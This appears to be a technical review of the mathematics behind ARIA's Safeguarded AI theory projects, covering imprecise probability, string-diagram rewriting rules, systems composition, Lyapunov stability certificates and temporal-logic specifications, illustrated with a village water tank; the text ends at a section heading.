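Of the three features that ARIA had said the language "should" have, uncertainty and the joining of models received plenty of attention, but version control received much less. Only Kammar's and Staton's project descriptions mention version control, and Kammar's project has closed. Gogioso's project, the only one whose title mentions verifying neural networks, has also closed. None of the descriptions refers to networks of the size that ARIA had in mind.

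None of the 22 descriptions mentions differential equations or games by name, although both are on ARIA's list of systems to model and some of the general frameworks may cover them. No description focuses on a particular system, such as a power grid, because ARIA left applications to another technical area. ARIA had also invited proposals from people who make mathematics videos and interactive tutorials, to help engineers learn the new methods, but no description mentions teaching materials.

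David Corfield leads the only project whose description mentions causality. He wants to use category theory to overcome the limits of philosophers' traditional formal methods. He and other Creators are working on causality, type theory and graded modal logic (which adds quantities to the logic of what must or may be true) to develop conceptual tools for the programme.

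## How can a model express both chance and ignorance?

In the model of the village's tank, the pump and the valve each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, as if those rates were known exactly. A manufacturer is more likely to know only a range, such as 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500. The chance that both devices fail on the same day then lies between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 250,000. The upper figure is four times the villagers' limit of one in a million, so the tank may not be safe enough, which a model with a single rate for each device would not show.

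Five of ARIA's theory projects worked on parts of this problem. Their leaders are Sam Staton in Oxford, Fabio Zanasi in London, Ohad Kammar, Vanessa Kosoy, and Pawel Sobocinski, who works with Eigil Rischel.

### Lower and upper probabilities

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg to show how a single distribution can be too precise. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single distribution justifies this preference. Red has a probability of 1/3, so green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, and the three probabilities would add up to less than 1.

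A credal set avoids the problem by keeping every distribution that fits the facts. For the urn, it contains all distributions in which red has probability 1/3. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Green has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while both are 1/3 for red. ARIA's limit on harm in every model of a class is therefore a limit on the upper probability of harm.

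Convexity also reduces computation. The urn's credal set has two corners, "all 60 are green" and "all 60 are blue", and every other member is a mixture of them. An event's smallest and largest probabilities always occur at corners, so a computer needs to check only those.

Ignorance about part of a model doesn't always make the answer imprecise. In the Monty Hall puzzle, one of three doors hides a car, and a contestant picks a door. The host then opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. If the contestant picked the car, the host can open either of the other doors, and nobody knows which he favours. Liell-Cock and Staton's software still gives exactly 2/3 as the probability of winning by switching.

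### One valve or two

A valve opens on demand with a probability *p*, known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and an engineer tests it twice. The results agree if it opens both times or stays shut both times. If the outcome of one test does not affect the other, then:

> P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

The chance of agreement lies between 0.50, when *p* is 0.5, and 0.52, when *p* is 0.4 or 0.6.

Now the engineer tests two separate valves once each. They open with probabilities *p* and *q*, and each of these may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6:

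> P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.6, the chance of agreement is 0.24 + 0.24, or 0.48. The highest possible chance is still 0.52, so the range is now 0.48 to 0.52.

In both cases, the valve in each test opens with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that records only this range for each test cannot give the right answer for both cases, so the language must also record which unknowns are shared. Even two different valves might share the same unknown *p* if they came from one production batch, which would bring the range back to 0.50 to 0.52.

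### Why order and grouping start to matter

People who build large models need to rearrange them without changing what they mean. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) wanted modellers to be able to do this in three ways: swap two steps if neither uses the other's result, add or delete a step whose result nothing uses, and move a step in front of an "if" when both branches begin with it. They showed that these changes are harmless in ordinary probability but cause problems once a model also contains unknowns with no assigned probabilities.

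Their example can be restated as an inspection of two sluice gates. The inspector tosses a fair coin and tests the north gate on heads or the south gate on tails. She reports "all well", "north stuck" or "south stuck". A gate sticks if a certain part is faulty, and nobody has a probability for that fault. If the two gates share one part, the reports "north stuck" and "south stuck" are always equally likely. If each gate has its own part, the north part might be faulty and the south part sound, in which case "north stuck" has probability 1/2 and "south stuck" has probability 0.

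A modeller can turn the first situation into the second by a series of permitted steps:

1. The model starts with one shared part. It draws the part's unknown state first and then tosses the coin.
2. Neither step uses the other's result, so the coin toss can come first.
3. The draw moves into the heads branch and the tails branch, so that each begins with it.
4. In the tails branch, the modeller gives the result of the draw a new label, which should make no difference.
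5. Each branch gains a second draw that it never uses, so that both branches now contain both labels.
6. Both draws move back in front of the coin toss.

The model now has two separate unknowns, one for each gate, and its credal set has grown.

Liell-Cock and Staton also give an older argument that goes further. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between two options, and t ⊕ u for a choice between them with no known odds. Then:

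> t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u)
>
> = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t)
>
> = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t)
>
> = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u)
>
> = t + u

The first and last lines use the fact that a choice between two identical options changes nothing. The second and fourth reorder the options of a choice, and the third swaps the coin toss with the unknown choice. If all these steps are allowed, a choice without odds is the same as a fair coin toss, which brings back the assumption of even odds that Dalrymple objected to.

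The usual mathematical treatment restricts some reordering of programs. It represents each program by a convex set of distributions, and when two programs are joined, the second one's unknowns can be resolved differently for each outcome of the first. The resulting bounds are valid but can be too wide. For example, if the coin toss comes before the shared part, the treatment allows the part to be faulty on heads and sound on tails.

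### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every unknown a name. Two draws in different branches have the same answer if they use the same name. Step 4 above can no longer turn one unknown into two, because relabelling the result doesn't change the unknown's name.

In this theory, a program represents a table with one ordinary probability distribution for each way of assigning values to its named unknowns. If a program has *k* yes-or-no unknowns, its table has 2ᵏ entries, and its credal set consists of all mixtures of them. When a modeller joins two programs, the new program has the named unknowns of both. If the same name has different meanings in the two programs, the modeller has to rename one before joining them.

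The theory is a version of a Markov category, with the names added. A Markov category is a category whose arrows behave like random processes, which can run one after another or side by side. It also has operations that copy a value or throw it away. Throwing away a process's output is the same as never running the process. Copying the output differs from running the process twice, because a copied coin toss always agrees with the original, while two tosses of a fair coin agree only half the time.

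The first of the paper's two main theorems shows that the credal set of a joined program always lies inside the set that the usual method gives, so the bounds are at least as tight. The second shows that the names don't carry needless detail, because making the theory treat more programs as equal would either equate programs with different credal sets or remove some of the freedom to rearrange programs.

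The paper acknowledges funding from Safeguarded AI and thanks several people, including Dalrymple and Kosoy, for discussions at ARIA's workshops. It first appeared in May 2024, before ARIA had made any awards, so the grant probably funded further work on an idea that already existed.

The theory covers only finitely many outcomes, which excludes a continuous water level. It also excludes programs that repeat a step without a fixed limit and introduce a new unknown each time. Each unknown is a single draw, so a modeller cannot learn its odds by drawing from it repeatedly.

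In 2026, Liell-Cock and Staton published a working prototype called IMP, again with ARIA's support. It is a small language embedded in the programming language Haskell, and its code, about 1,200 lines, is public. IMP translates a program into a graph of yes-or-no choices, gives each ordinary coin toss its fixed probability and leaves the unknown choices open. In one example, a robot must make two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move has between a 0.6 and 0.9 probability of success. IMP calculates that the robot's probability of reaching the goal is between 0.36 and 0.81.

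To find exact bounds, IMP tries every combination of values for the unknowns, so 20 unknowns require about a million passes. A general shortcut is unlikely, because computing these bounds belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. IMP also has a fast method that needs only one pass, but its bounds are often loose. For example, if "north stuck" scores 10, "south stuck" scores −10 and the gates share a part, the average score is exactly 0, but the fast method puts it between −5 and 5. A third method searches for the worst case step by step, but it can return a case that isn't the worst, so it cannot support a safety proof by itself.

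A modeller could easily get the valve wrong even with names. IMP's shorthand for a coin whose bias lies between two limits makes an unknown choice between the limits and then tosses the coin. For one test of the valve, this gives the correct range of 0.4 to 0.6. But if a modeller makes the choice once and tosses twice, the chance of agreement is exactly 0.52, because 0.4, 0.6 and any mixture of the two cases all give that figure. The true lower bound is 0.50, which occurs when *p* is 0.5, but the model omits that possibility. Adding 0.5 as a third option corrects this answer, but no finite list of options can reproduce the whole credal set for two tests, because every value of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 is a separate corner of it.

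### Complete equations for diagrams

Zanasi's project concerns rules for rewriting models drawn as string diagrams. The rules are sound if they never equate two diagrams with different meanings, and complete if they can turn any diagram into any other with the same meaning. With complete rules, a proof search needs only the diagrams to show that two models are equivalent.

*A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) gives sound and complete rules for proving that two diagrams are equivalent, where the diagrams combine logic gates, coin tosses with known odds and a gate that conditions on evidence. Its co-authors include Zanasi and Alexandra Silva, who leads another ARIA project. The rules can prove, for example, that John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin is equivalent to tossing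 a fair one. The player tosses the biased coin twice, starts again if the results match, and otherwise keeps the first result. If *p* is the probability of heads, then heads then tails and tails then heads both have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the kept result is fair.

Some familiar rules of logic had to be dropped. "*x* and *x*" normally equals *x*, but *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes* (2026) points out that this fails when *x* is random. If each *x* is a separate toss of a fair coin, both come up heads only a quarter of the time.

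Piedeleu and colleagues proved completeness for diagrams without conditioning by showing how to rewrite any diagram into a standard form. This form lists the probability of each output for every input, and two diagrams with the same meaning have the same standard form. The standard form can be enormous, because *n* yes-or-no inputs have 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. A derivation between two diagrams with the same meaning therefore always exists, but it may be far too long to use. The paper came out in August 2024, when ARIA's grants were just starting, so most of the work must predate the funding.

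These rules cover chance but not ignorance. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) added ignorance in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, with ARIA's support. Besides input and output wires, their boxes have a third kind of wire that carries the unknown choices the box uses. They took the existing rules for diagrams without conditioning and added one component, which outputs true or false with no known odds, and one equation, which makes discarding this output the same as never producing it. The result is a complete set of rules for a version of Liell-Cock and Staton's theory in which all values are true or false. They then put the conditioning gate back so that models can also take account of evidence.

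Continuous quantities need different rules. *Graphical Quadratic Algebra* (Stein, Zanasi and colleagues, 2024) gives complete rules for Gaussian processes, whose random quantities follow bell curves, and for a version that adds nondeterminism. It applies them to electrical circuits with noisy components, among other things. The paper appeared in March 2024, before ARIA opened its call. Neither set of rules covers a tank whose valve is either open or shut while its water level follows a bell curve.

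### Functions as random values

A controller is a function from sensor readings to commands. A world model needs probability distributions over functions if it treats controllers as values or represents uncertainty about how a pump's output depends on its voltage.

Ordinary probability rests on measure theory, which assigns probabilities to many sets of outcomes but not to all. On the number line, it uses the Borel sets, which mathematicians build from intervals in countably many steps. To make functions random, a mathematician has to choose which sets of functions receive a probability, and the choice should ensure that if a function *f* and its input *x* are both random, *f*(*x*) has a well-defined distribution. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice achieves this for all Borel functions on the number line, which include almost every function anyone would write down. Continuous functions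 on a bounded interval cause no difficulty, so engineers can model a random temperature curve. But a controller that abruptly opens a valve at 180 centimetres isn't continuous, and the designers of a general language cannot know in advance which functions people will write in it.

Kammar, Staton and two colleagues introduced quasi-Borel spaces in 2017 to solve this problem. Measure theory starts with the sets that have probabilities. A quasi-Borel space starts with the permitted ways of turning a random number into an outcome. Three conditions apply:

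- Ignoring the random number and always giving the same outcome is permitted.
- Any permitted way remains permitted if a Borel function first transforms the random number.
- It is permitted to divide the number line into countably many Borel pieces and use a different permitted way on each.

A random function is permitted if applying it to every permitted random input gives a permitted random output, so the distribution of *f*(*x*) exists by definition.

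According to ARIA's description, Kammar's team planned to base its core language on this mathematics and make it suitable for automatic type-checking. Teams working on imprecise probability, for example, could embed their formalisms in it or embed it in theirs. Quasi-Borel spaces alone do not provide choices that have no assigned probabilities. Liell-Cock and Staton suggested in 2024 that these spaces might be suitable for extending the named unknowns to functions, since both theories start from random elements, but left this for later work.

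### Learning when the hypotheses are incomplete

Kosoy approaches ignorance from learning theory. An ordinary Bayesian learner averages over hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and each hypothesis must assign a probability to everything the learner might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises the decision rule as choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value.

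The village might have to choose between a valve that works with a probability of 0.55 and another whose probability lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. A Bayesian who treats all values in that range as equally likely expects 0.6 from the second valve and buys it. An infra-Bayesian compares 0.55 with the second valve's worst case, 0.4, and buys the first. The first valve has the better guarantee, but the second may be more reliable, and the wider the range, the more the village may lose by being cautious.

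According to ARIA, Kosoy's project has two main topics. The first is regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners, which limit how much a learner loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. The second is ambiguous online learning, in which a learner makes a series of predictions from incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis might specify that the valve never opens in frost, but not what it does on other days. Kosoy published *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) on the second topic, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) lists it as appearing in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

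Kosoy's project addresses how repeated observations reduce ignorance, which Liell-Cock and Staton deliberately left out. In its description of the project, ARIA does not mention a notation for writing models or a way to join them.

### Whether the approaches fit together

The strongest link is between the Oxford and London projects, because Sarkis and Zanasi proved their rules complete for a version of the Oxford theory. Sobocinski and Rischel's project also starts from Markov categories, and ARIA describes it as an attempt to combine them with diagrams for logic. In a logic diagram, a wire between two boxes means that some value satisfies both, while in a probability diagram it means a sum over all values, weighted by probability. A combined language has to keep these meanings separate. ARIA's description does not mention choices that have no probabilities assigned.

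Infra-Bayesianism agrees with credal sets on simple questions, such as the lower probability of an event, which is the worst-case value of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The approaches can differ on whether an unknown can depend on what else happens. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* recommends worst-case reasoning for environments that may respond to the agent's policy. In the Oxford theory, a named unknown has the same answer whatever else happens in the model.

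One fixed answer is right for a faulty part, but villagers may draw more water when they see that the tank is full. To describe them with named unknowns, a modeller needs a separate name for each situation they might react to. If they decide every hour whether to draw water, a day contains 24 yes-or-no unknowns, or about 17 million combinations. If they can also react to whether the level is low, middling or high, there are 72 unknowns and nearly 5 × 10²¹ combinations, far too many for IMP's exact method. The usual treatment, which settles unknowns again after every outcome, suits the villagers much better but is wrong for the shared part. A language for both would have to let the modeller specify which unknowns can depend on earlier outcomes.

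No published theory from these projects yet combines named unknowns, continuous quantities and random functions.

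## How can models of different kinds be joined into one?

A model of a whole waterworks would need several of the formalisms on ARIA's list, and ARIA had marked joining such different kinds of model as critical. The most general approach among its theory projects comes from David Jaz Myers's team at Topos Research UK, with Sophie Libkind, Owen Lynch, David Spivak and James Fairbanks. Their framework, double categorical systems theory, specifies what any formalism must supply before people can compose and compare models written in it, rather than picking one formalism for everything.

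### Systems, wires and maps

There is no agreed definition of a "system", and Libkind and Myers (2025) argue in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* that none is needed. One person may mean a set of equations and another a diagram of stocks and flows. Each notion becomes a *systems theory* once somebody specifies what a system is, what its interface is (the part its surroundings can observe or influence), how interfaces connect, which system results from connecting them, and what counts as a map from one system to another.

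A map sends each state of one system to a state of another, consistently with how both change. A map from a detailed model to a simpler one is a coarse-graining. A map from a clock to a model is one of the model's possible histories, because it assigns a state to every tick. A map from a system that never changes to a model picks out a steady state of the model. Two other papers, *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) and *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026), deal with the behaviour of systems that involve nondeterminism or chance.

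Category theorists already had good accounts of how to wire systems together, but Libkind and Myers objected that the two standard ones left out maps between systems. John Baez and colleagues had added maps, but only between systems with identical interfaces. Kenny Courser removed that restriction in his thesis, but he had to assume that every interface divides cleanly into inputs and outputs.

The new framework uses a double category with interfaces as its objects and two kinds of arrow between them. One kind is a way of wiring interfaces together, and the other is a map from one interface to another. A square has wirings on two opposite sides and maps on the other two, and it guarantees that the maps are compatible with the wirings. Given such a square, maps between the parts combine into a map between the wholes.

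### Two tanks in series

Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower one. They hold x and y cubic metres of water, and u cubic metres an hour flow into the upper tank. Writing x′ for the rate of change of x:

> x′ = u − x
>
> y′ = x − 2y

The upper tank loses x cubic metres an hour, all of which enters the lower tank, and the lower tank loses 2y.

The steady state of the joined tanks can be found one tank at a time, without solving the two equations together. The upper tank is steady when x = u, and it then releases as much as it receives. The lower tank is steady when its contents are half its inflow. With an inflow of 4, the upper tank settles at 4 and releases 4 an hour, so the lower tank settles at 2.

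In the double category, each steady state is a map from an unchanging system into a tank, along with an interface map that records the flows, which are 4 in and 4 out for both tanks. The square exists only if the flow leaving the upper tank equals the flow entering the lower one. Since both are 4, the two maps combine into a map that picks out the steady state (4, 2) of the joined system. If we instead chose the lower tank's steady state for an inflow of 6, which is y = 3, the flows would differ and there would be no square.

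In 2015, Spivak published a version of this for steady states that treats their composition as matrix arithmetic. Myers cites it in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2020). Each tank has a table with a row for every possible inflow and a column for every possible outflow, and each entry counts the steady states with that pair of flows. Multiplying the two tables as matrices gives the table for the tanks in series, because the multiplication sums over every flow that the connecting pipe could carry.

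A modeller can also use maps to replace parts. Two identical upper tanks side by side, each with inflow u, together hold s = x₁ + x₂, and s′ = 2u − s. A single tank with twice the inflow reproduces their total exactly. The interface map doubles the inflow and adds the outflows, so the modeller can replace the pair with the single tank without changing the lower tank.

Libkind and Myers built systems theories for three styles of composition. Differential equations and decision processes compose by feeding outputs into inputs, mechanical systems by sharing variables, and Petri nets by gluing diagrams together at marked places. These cover much of ARIA's list, but models can be composed only within a single systems theory. To join a Petri net of pump repairs to the equations for the tanks, the modeller must first translate both into a common theory. One option is to replace the Petri net's tokens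 with average quantities that obey differential equations. The number of free mechanics might then be 1.5, and the model would no longer include the chance that both mechanics are busy on the day the pump breaks. The framework can express whether a translation preserves the connections between models, but the modeller still has to decide which details to leave out.

### A pump that switches on and off

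A pump now replaces the constant inflow, delivering 8 cubic metres an hour when it is on. It switches on when the upper tank falls to 3 and off when the tank rises to 5.

The model now needs a variable for the pump's mode, an equation for each mode, conditions that trigger a switch, and a rule for how the rest of the state changes at a switch. Here the water level stays the same, but in a model of a bouncing ball the velocity would reverse. Time has to consist of smooth stretches separated by instantaneous jumps. The switching conditions also have to leave some time between jumps. If the pump switched both on and off at a level of 4, it would have to switch endlessly without any time passing, and the equations would give no next state.

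With the gap between 3 and 5, the upper tank keeps filling for about half an hour and then draining for about half an hour. The joined system therefore has no steady state for the earlier method to find. The tanks still hold 4 and 2 cubic metres on average, because the pump runs half the time and the equations are linear. In a real tank, the outflow depends on the square root of the depth, so the averages would not follow so simply from the average inflow.

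According to ARIA, Myers's team planned to study when one model of such a hybrid system can safely replace another. Amar Hadzihasanovic's project in Tallinn studies changes of mode in Petri nets. An ordinary net has a fixed set of places and events, whereas a change of mode in a *multimodal* net can add or remove them. During a drought, the village might start issuing permits to draw water, which requires places and events that don't exist in a normal year. The theory must then specify what happens to unused permits when the drought ends and their place disappears. ARIA described plans for a diagrammatic syntax and a semantics based on category theory. As of November 2026, the team does not seem to have published a paper on multimodal nets.

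### Stability from the parts

The steady state (4, 2) is only useful if the tanks return to it after a disturbance. The ARIA-supported paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, April 2026) shows how to prove this for a whole system from proofs about its parts.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985, pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. If the upper tank starts with at most 4 cubic metres and its inflow never exceeds 4, it never holds more than 4. Likewise, if the lower tank starts with at most 2 and its inflow never exceeds 4, it never holds more than 2. The upper tank's outflow equals its contents, so the outflow never exceeds 4. This satisfies the assumption about the lower tank's inflow, so both limits hold when the tanks are connected.

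Capucci and Myers prove a general rule of this kind. The guarantees of the parts, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply the assumptions of all the parts, and the guarantees of the parts must imply the guarantee claimed for the whole. The rule covers *generalised Moore machines*, which have a state, an output that depends only on that state, and a way for inputs to change the state. These include automata, controlled differential equations and some Markov decision processes. Loops do not make the argument circular, because each guarantee depends on the present state and so holds before the next input arrives. Under another rule, a detailed model gets a certificate if it maps to a simpler model that has one.

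For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function. This is a differentiable function φ of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies:

> φ′ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

Here a is how far the input departs from its normal value. The function α is zero when a is zero and positive otherwise, while κ starts at zero and increases without bound. While the input is normal, φ has to shrink, which brings the system back to equilibrium. When the input is not normal, φ can grow only until κ(φ) reaches α(a). Engineers call this property input-to-state stability, and they can check the inequality without solving the equations.

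For the tanks, let X = x − 4, Y = y − 2 and U = u − 4 be the departures from normal. The squares X² and Y² serve as Lyapunov functions:

> (X²)′ = 2X(U − X) ≤ U² − X²
>
> (Y²)′ = 2Y(X − 2Y) ≤ ½X² − 2Y²

Adding the two lines gives:

> (X² + Y²)′ ≤ U² − ½X² − 2Y² ≤ U² − ½(X² + Y²)

So X² + Y² is a Lyapunov function for the pair. The upper tank contributes −X², which more than cancels the +½X² that its outflow causes in the lower tank.

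Capucci and Myers turn this margin into a condition. Connecting two systems in series uses up some *slack*, a function large enough to convert the upstream guarantee into the downstream assumption. For the tanks, the slack is half of φ. Slacks add up as the model grows, and what remains of φ after subtracting them must still increase from zero without bound. The assumption about the outside world must also depend only on outside input, not on the system's own output.

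A correct certificate can fail this test even if the systems are stable. For example, (Y²)′ ≤ X² − 3Y² also holds for the lower tank, but adding it to the upper tank's inequality leaves U² − 3Y², which has no term to make X shrink. Replacing Y² with ½Y² easily fixes this example, but a modeller assembling a hundred components from different teams would need all their certificates to be scaled compatibly.

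Adding the functions also loses information. If the inflow varies between 3 and 5, the combined inequality shows only that the lower tank ends up holding between about 0.6 and 3.4 cubic metres. Applying the upper tank's certificate first and then the lower tank's gives the exact range, 1.5 to 2.5.

Control theorists already knew that input-to-state stable systems in series are stable. Capucci and Myers add an algebra that treats stability much like the safety of automata. The talk abstract *Double categorical right modules as the algebra of coupled dynamical systems* describes the link: a steady state is a map into a system, while a Lyapunov function amounts to a map out of it into something simpler, such as a single quantity that decays. But their paper's general theorem did not cover Lyapunov functions, so they had to build that case separately. They leave software to future work, along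 with properties that concern a whole history instead of the state at each moment.

### A logic of systems

Matteo Capucci's own project aims to connect the many logics in which people state such properties, each with its own rules for time, chance and quantity. The shared idea is to attach to every system the statements one can make about it, and to use maps between systems to carry statements backwards, from the target system to the source. For instance, the map from the two parallel tanks to a single tank turns "s is at most 8" into "x₁ + x₂ is at most 8".

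In a set of slides, Myers treats a specification as a predicate on a system's histories over intervals of time. Such a predicate must hold over a long interval whenever it holds over all sufficiently short pieces of it. "The level never exceeds 5" meets this condition, but "the pump switches at most once" does not, because a pump that switches once in each half-hour switches twice in the hour. The modeller can still express that limit by adding a counter to the state.

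The logic was still under development in August 2026, when Nachmany (2026) presented part of it in an Oxford talk, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*. A hyperdoctrine is a standard categorical model of logic that assigns statements to each type of thing, with rules for substitution and for phrases such as "there exists". Nachmany related hyperdoctrines to systems with certificates and sketched a programme for extending the method to other logics.

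Two further projects were to supply groundwork. Nicola Gambino's project concerns profunctors, which record all the ways in which two things are related, whereas a relation records only whether they are. Libkind and Myers use a double-categorical relative of profunctors to describe how wirings act on systems. The Glasgow group GLAIVE wanted a type theory in which programmers could write such categorical structures directly and prove theorems about them. A type theory is a kind of programming language whose types can express mathematical statements.

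### Linking models by numbers

Radu Calinescu's team in York took a narrower approach, and their software already runs on a laptop. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes ULTIMATE, an open-source tool that links six types of stochastic model, including discrete- and continuous-time Markov chains, decision processes and games. ULTIMATE computes a property of one model, such as a probability of success, and inserts the resulting number into another as a parameter. The remaining parameters come from data or expert knowledge.

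Their main example is a robot arm that helps a person put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds. A second covers the machine-learning monitor that assesses whether the person is all right, and a third covers the controller that sets how often the monitor uses a fast classifier rather than a more accurate one. The results are inputs to a model of the dressing itself, in which the robot must choose between dressing the person slowly and quickly without directly observing how they are.

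The monitor and its controller depend on each other, since the choice of classifier affects the monitor's accuracy and the accuracy affects the choice. ULTIMATE finds such circles, turns each into a set of equations and solves them numerically. Another of the case studies pairs a motion sensor with a smart light. With invented numbers, suppose the sensor detects an object with probability 0.8 in bright light and 0.3 in dim light. After a detection, the light is bright with probability 0.8, and after a miss with probability 0.2. If d is the long-run probability of detection and b that of bright light, then:

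> d = 0.3 + 0.5b
>
> b = 0.2 + 0.6d

The solution is d ≈ 0.57 and b ≈ 0.54.

| Case study | Models linked | Circular? | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-assisted dressing | Three Markov chains and a partially observed decision process | Yes | 3.10 s |
| Motion sensor and smart light | Two Markov chains | Yes | 2.30 s and 3.00 s |
| Supervised robot fleet | A decision process for each robot and a Markov chain | No | 0.03 s |
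| Currency trading and disk power | Two Markov chains, one in continuous time | Yes | 1.50 s |
| Two robots avoiding collision | A game and a Markov chain | No | 2.60 s |

Calinescu and colleagues averaged these times over ten runs. The speed is encouraging, though they note that other kinds of system need further experiments. The models use variables with finite ranges, so they cannot represent the exact water level in a tank. In the trading example, ULTIMATE searches for parameter values that nearly satisfy the circular equations, so the answer is a numerical estimate, not a proof certificate. The algorithm's correctness theorem assumes that the solver finds the relevant solution.

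Passing a single number between models can also discard information that matters. In the invented sensor example, an intruder might care about the chance of two misses in a row. Two models that share only the averages d and b would treat the misses as independent and give 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18. But a miss tends to leave the light dim, which raises the chance of another miss to 0.60, so the true figure is about 0.26. Splitting the system into two models preserves the long-run average but not the probability of consecutive misses. A modeller who needs that probability has to put the sensor and the light in one model.

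### Simpler models and approximate ones

Fernando Rosas's project at Sussex is about choosing which details to drop. ARIA distinguishes "effective" from "leaky" abstractions in its description of the project but doesn't define them. In ordinary usage, an abstraction is leaky if the details it hides still affect the answer. The total water in the two parallel tanks is a sound abstraction, because its rate of change depends only on the total and the inflow. For the two tanks in series, the total is a leaky abstraction, because its rate of change also depends on how the water is divided between them. If the inflow is 4 cubic metres an hour and the tanks hold 6 cubic metres in all, the total stays constant when they hold 4 and 2, but rises by 4 an hour when all the water is in the upper tank.

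Filippo Bonchi's project in Pisa deals with models that match only approximately. If a simplified model of the upper tank gets the outflow wrong by at most 0.2, the contents of the lower tank are wrong by at most 0.1, provided both versions start with the same amount. A theory of distances between behaviours should yield bounds like this however the components are connected. Errors can grow when a model uses one component repeatedly. Replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability 0.6 changes the probability of either result of one toss by 0.1, but it raises the probability of two heads in two tosses by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36. Bonchi planned to move from a mathematical setting where models can copy and discard values to a more general one that doesn't require those operations.

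### Loops and switches

In systems like the tanks, the complete histories of the parts determine those of the whole. A history of the pair is any combination of one history from each tank in which the flows agree along the pipe. A modeller can work these out one tank at a time if the tanks are in series, but in a loop each tank's history depends on the other's, and finding two that agree may be as hard as solving the whole system. Libkind and Myers acknowledge more broadly that it is sometimes impossible to characterise all the behaviours of a composite from those of its parts, although one can often derive some of them.

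Suppose a pipe returns a fraction r of the lower tank's outflow to the upper tank, on top of the fresh inflow of 4. A steady state then requires x = 4 + r × 2y and 2y = x, so x = 4/(1 − r). If r is a half, the upper tank settles at 8. If r is 1, no water leaves and the tanks fill without limit, so the loop has no steady state, even though each tank alone has one for every constant inflow. The rule for composing steady states still gives the right answer, since no pair of the tanks' steady states has matching flows, but it doesn't guarantee that a matching pair exists.

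A loop can also amplify small errors. The upper tank settles at 40 cubic metres when r = 0.90, but at 80 when r = 0.95. A bound on one component's error is therefore of little use unless the theory also accounts for this amplification.

Switching can even destroy stability. Consider a system with two modes:

> Mode 1: p′ = −0.1p + q, q′ = −10p − 0.1q
>
> Mode 2: p′ = −0.1p + 10q, q′ = −p − 0.1q

In either mode alone, the state spirals in to zero. But if the system starts at p = 1 and q = 0 in mode 1 and changes mode whenever p or q reaches zero, the state ends each quarter-turn about three times as far from zero as it began. Each mode has a Lyapunov function, but no single function works for both. To prove a hybrid system stable, a modeller needs one function that shrinks in every mode, or more information about when the switches happen.

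The pump is a smaller example of the same need. Its inflow is always 4 above or 4 below normal, so the upper tank's certificate shows only that the level ends up between 0 and 8. The actual range of 3 to 5 comes from the switching rule, which belongs to neither the tank nor the pump by itself.

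## How are safety specifications stated and their proofs checked?

The villagers want to drain their tank for cleaning, but it is raining. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses whole-numbered water levels from 0 to 10, starting at 3. Each minute, the level falls by one with probability 2/3 and rises by one with probability 1/3. Draining ends if the level reaches 0, and the tank overflows if it reaches 10.

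### Claims about the course of events

The villagers have two requirements:

> P(G (level < 10)) ≥ 0.99
>
> P((level < 10) U (level = 0)) ≥ 0.99

The formulas inside the outer brackets are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment from now on". The formula "a U b", read "a until b", means that b happens eventually and that a holds at every moment before then. Under the first requirement, the chance that the tank ever overflows must be at most 1%. Under the second, the chance that it empties without overflowing first must be at least 99%. If a blocked drain kept the water at level 5 forever, the tank would meet the first requirement but not the second.

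The claims in ARIA's 2024 call were about particular times, such as the level at noon. Temporal logic can also describe events whose timing nobody knows in advance.

A further operator, F, means "now or at some later moment". GF means "infinitely often", because at every moment there is another occurrence still to come. FG means "from some moment on, always". "If the tank runs low infinitely often, the pump refills it infinitely often" is written GF low → GF full.

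The ω-regular properties are a slightly larger class than those linear temporal logic can express. They include every requirement on an infinite history that an automaton with finitely many states can check. One example outside linear temporal logic is "the valve is open at every even-numbered minute, whatever it does in between".

### A certificate for the draining tank

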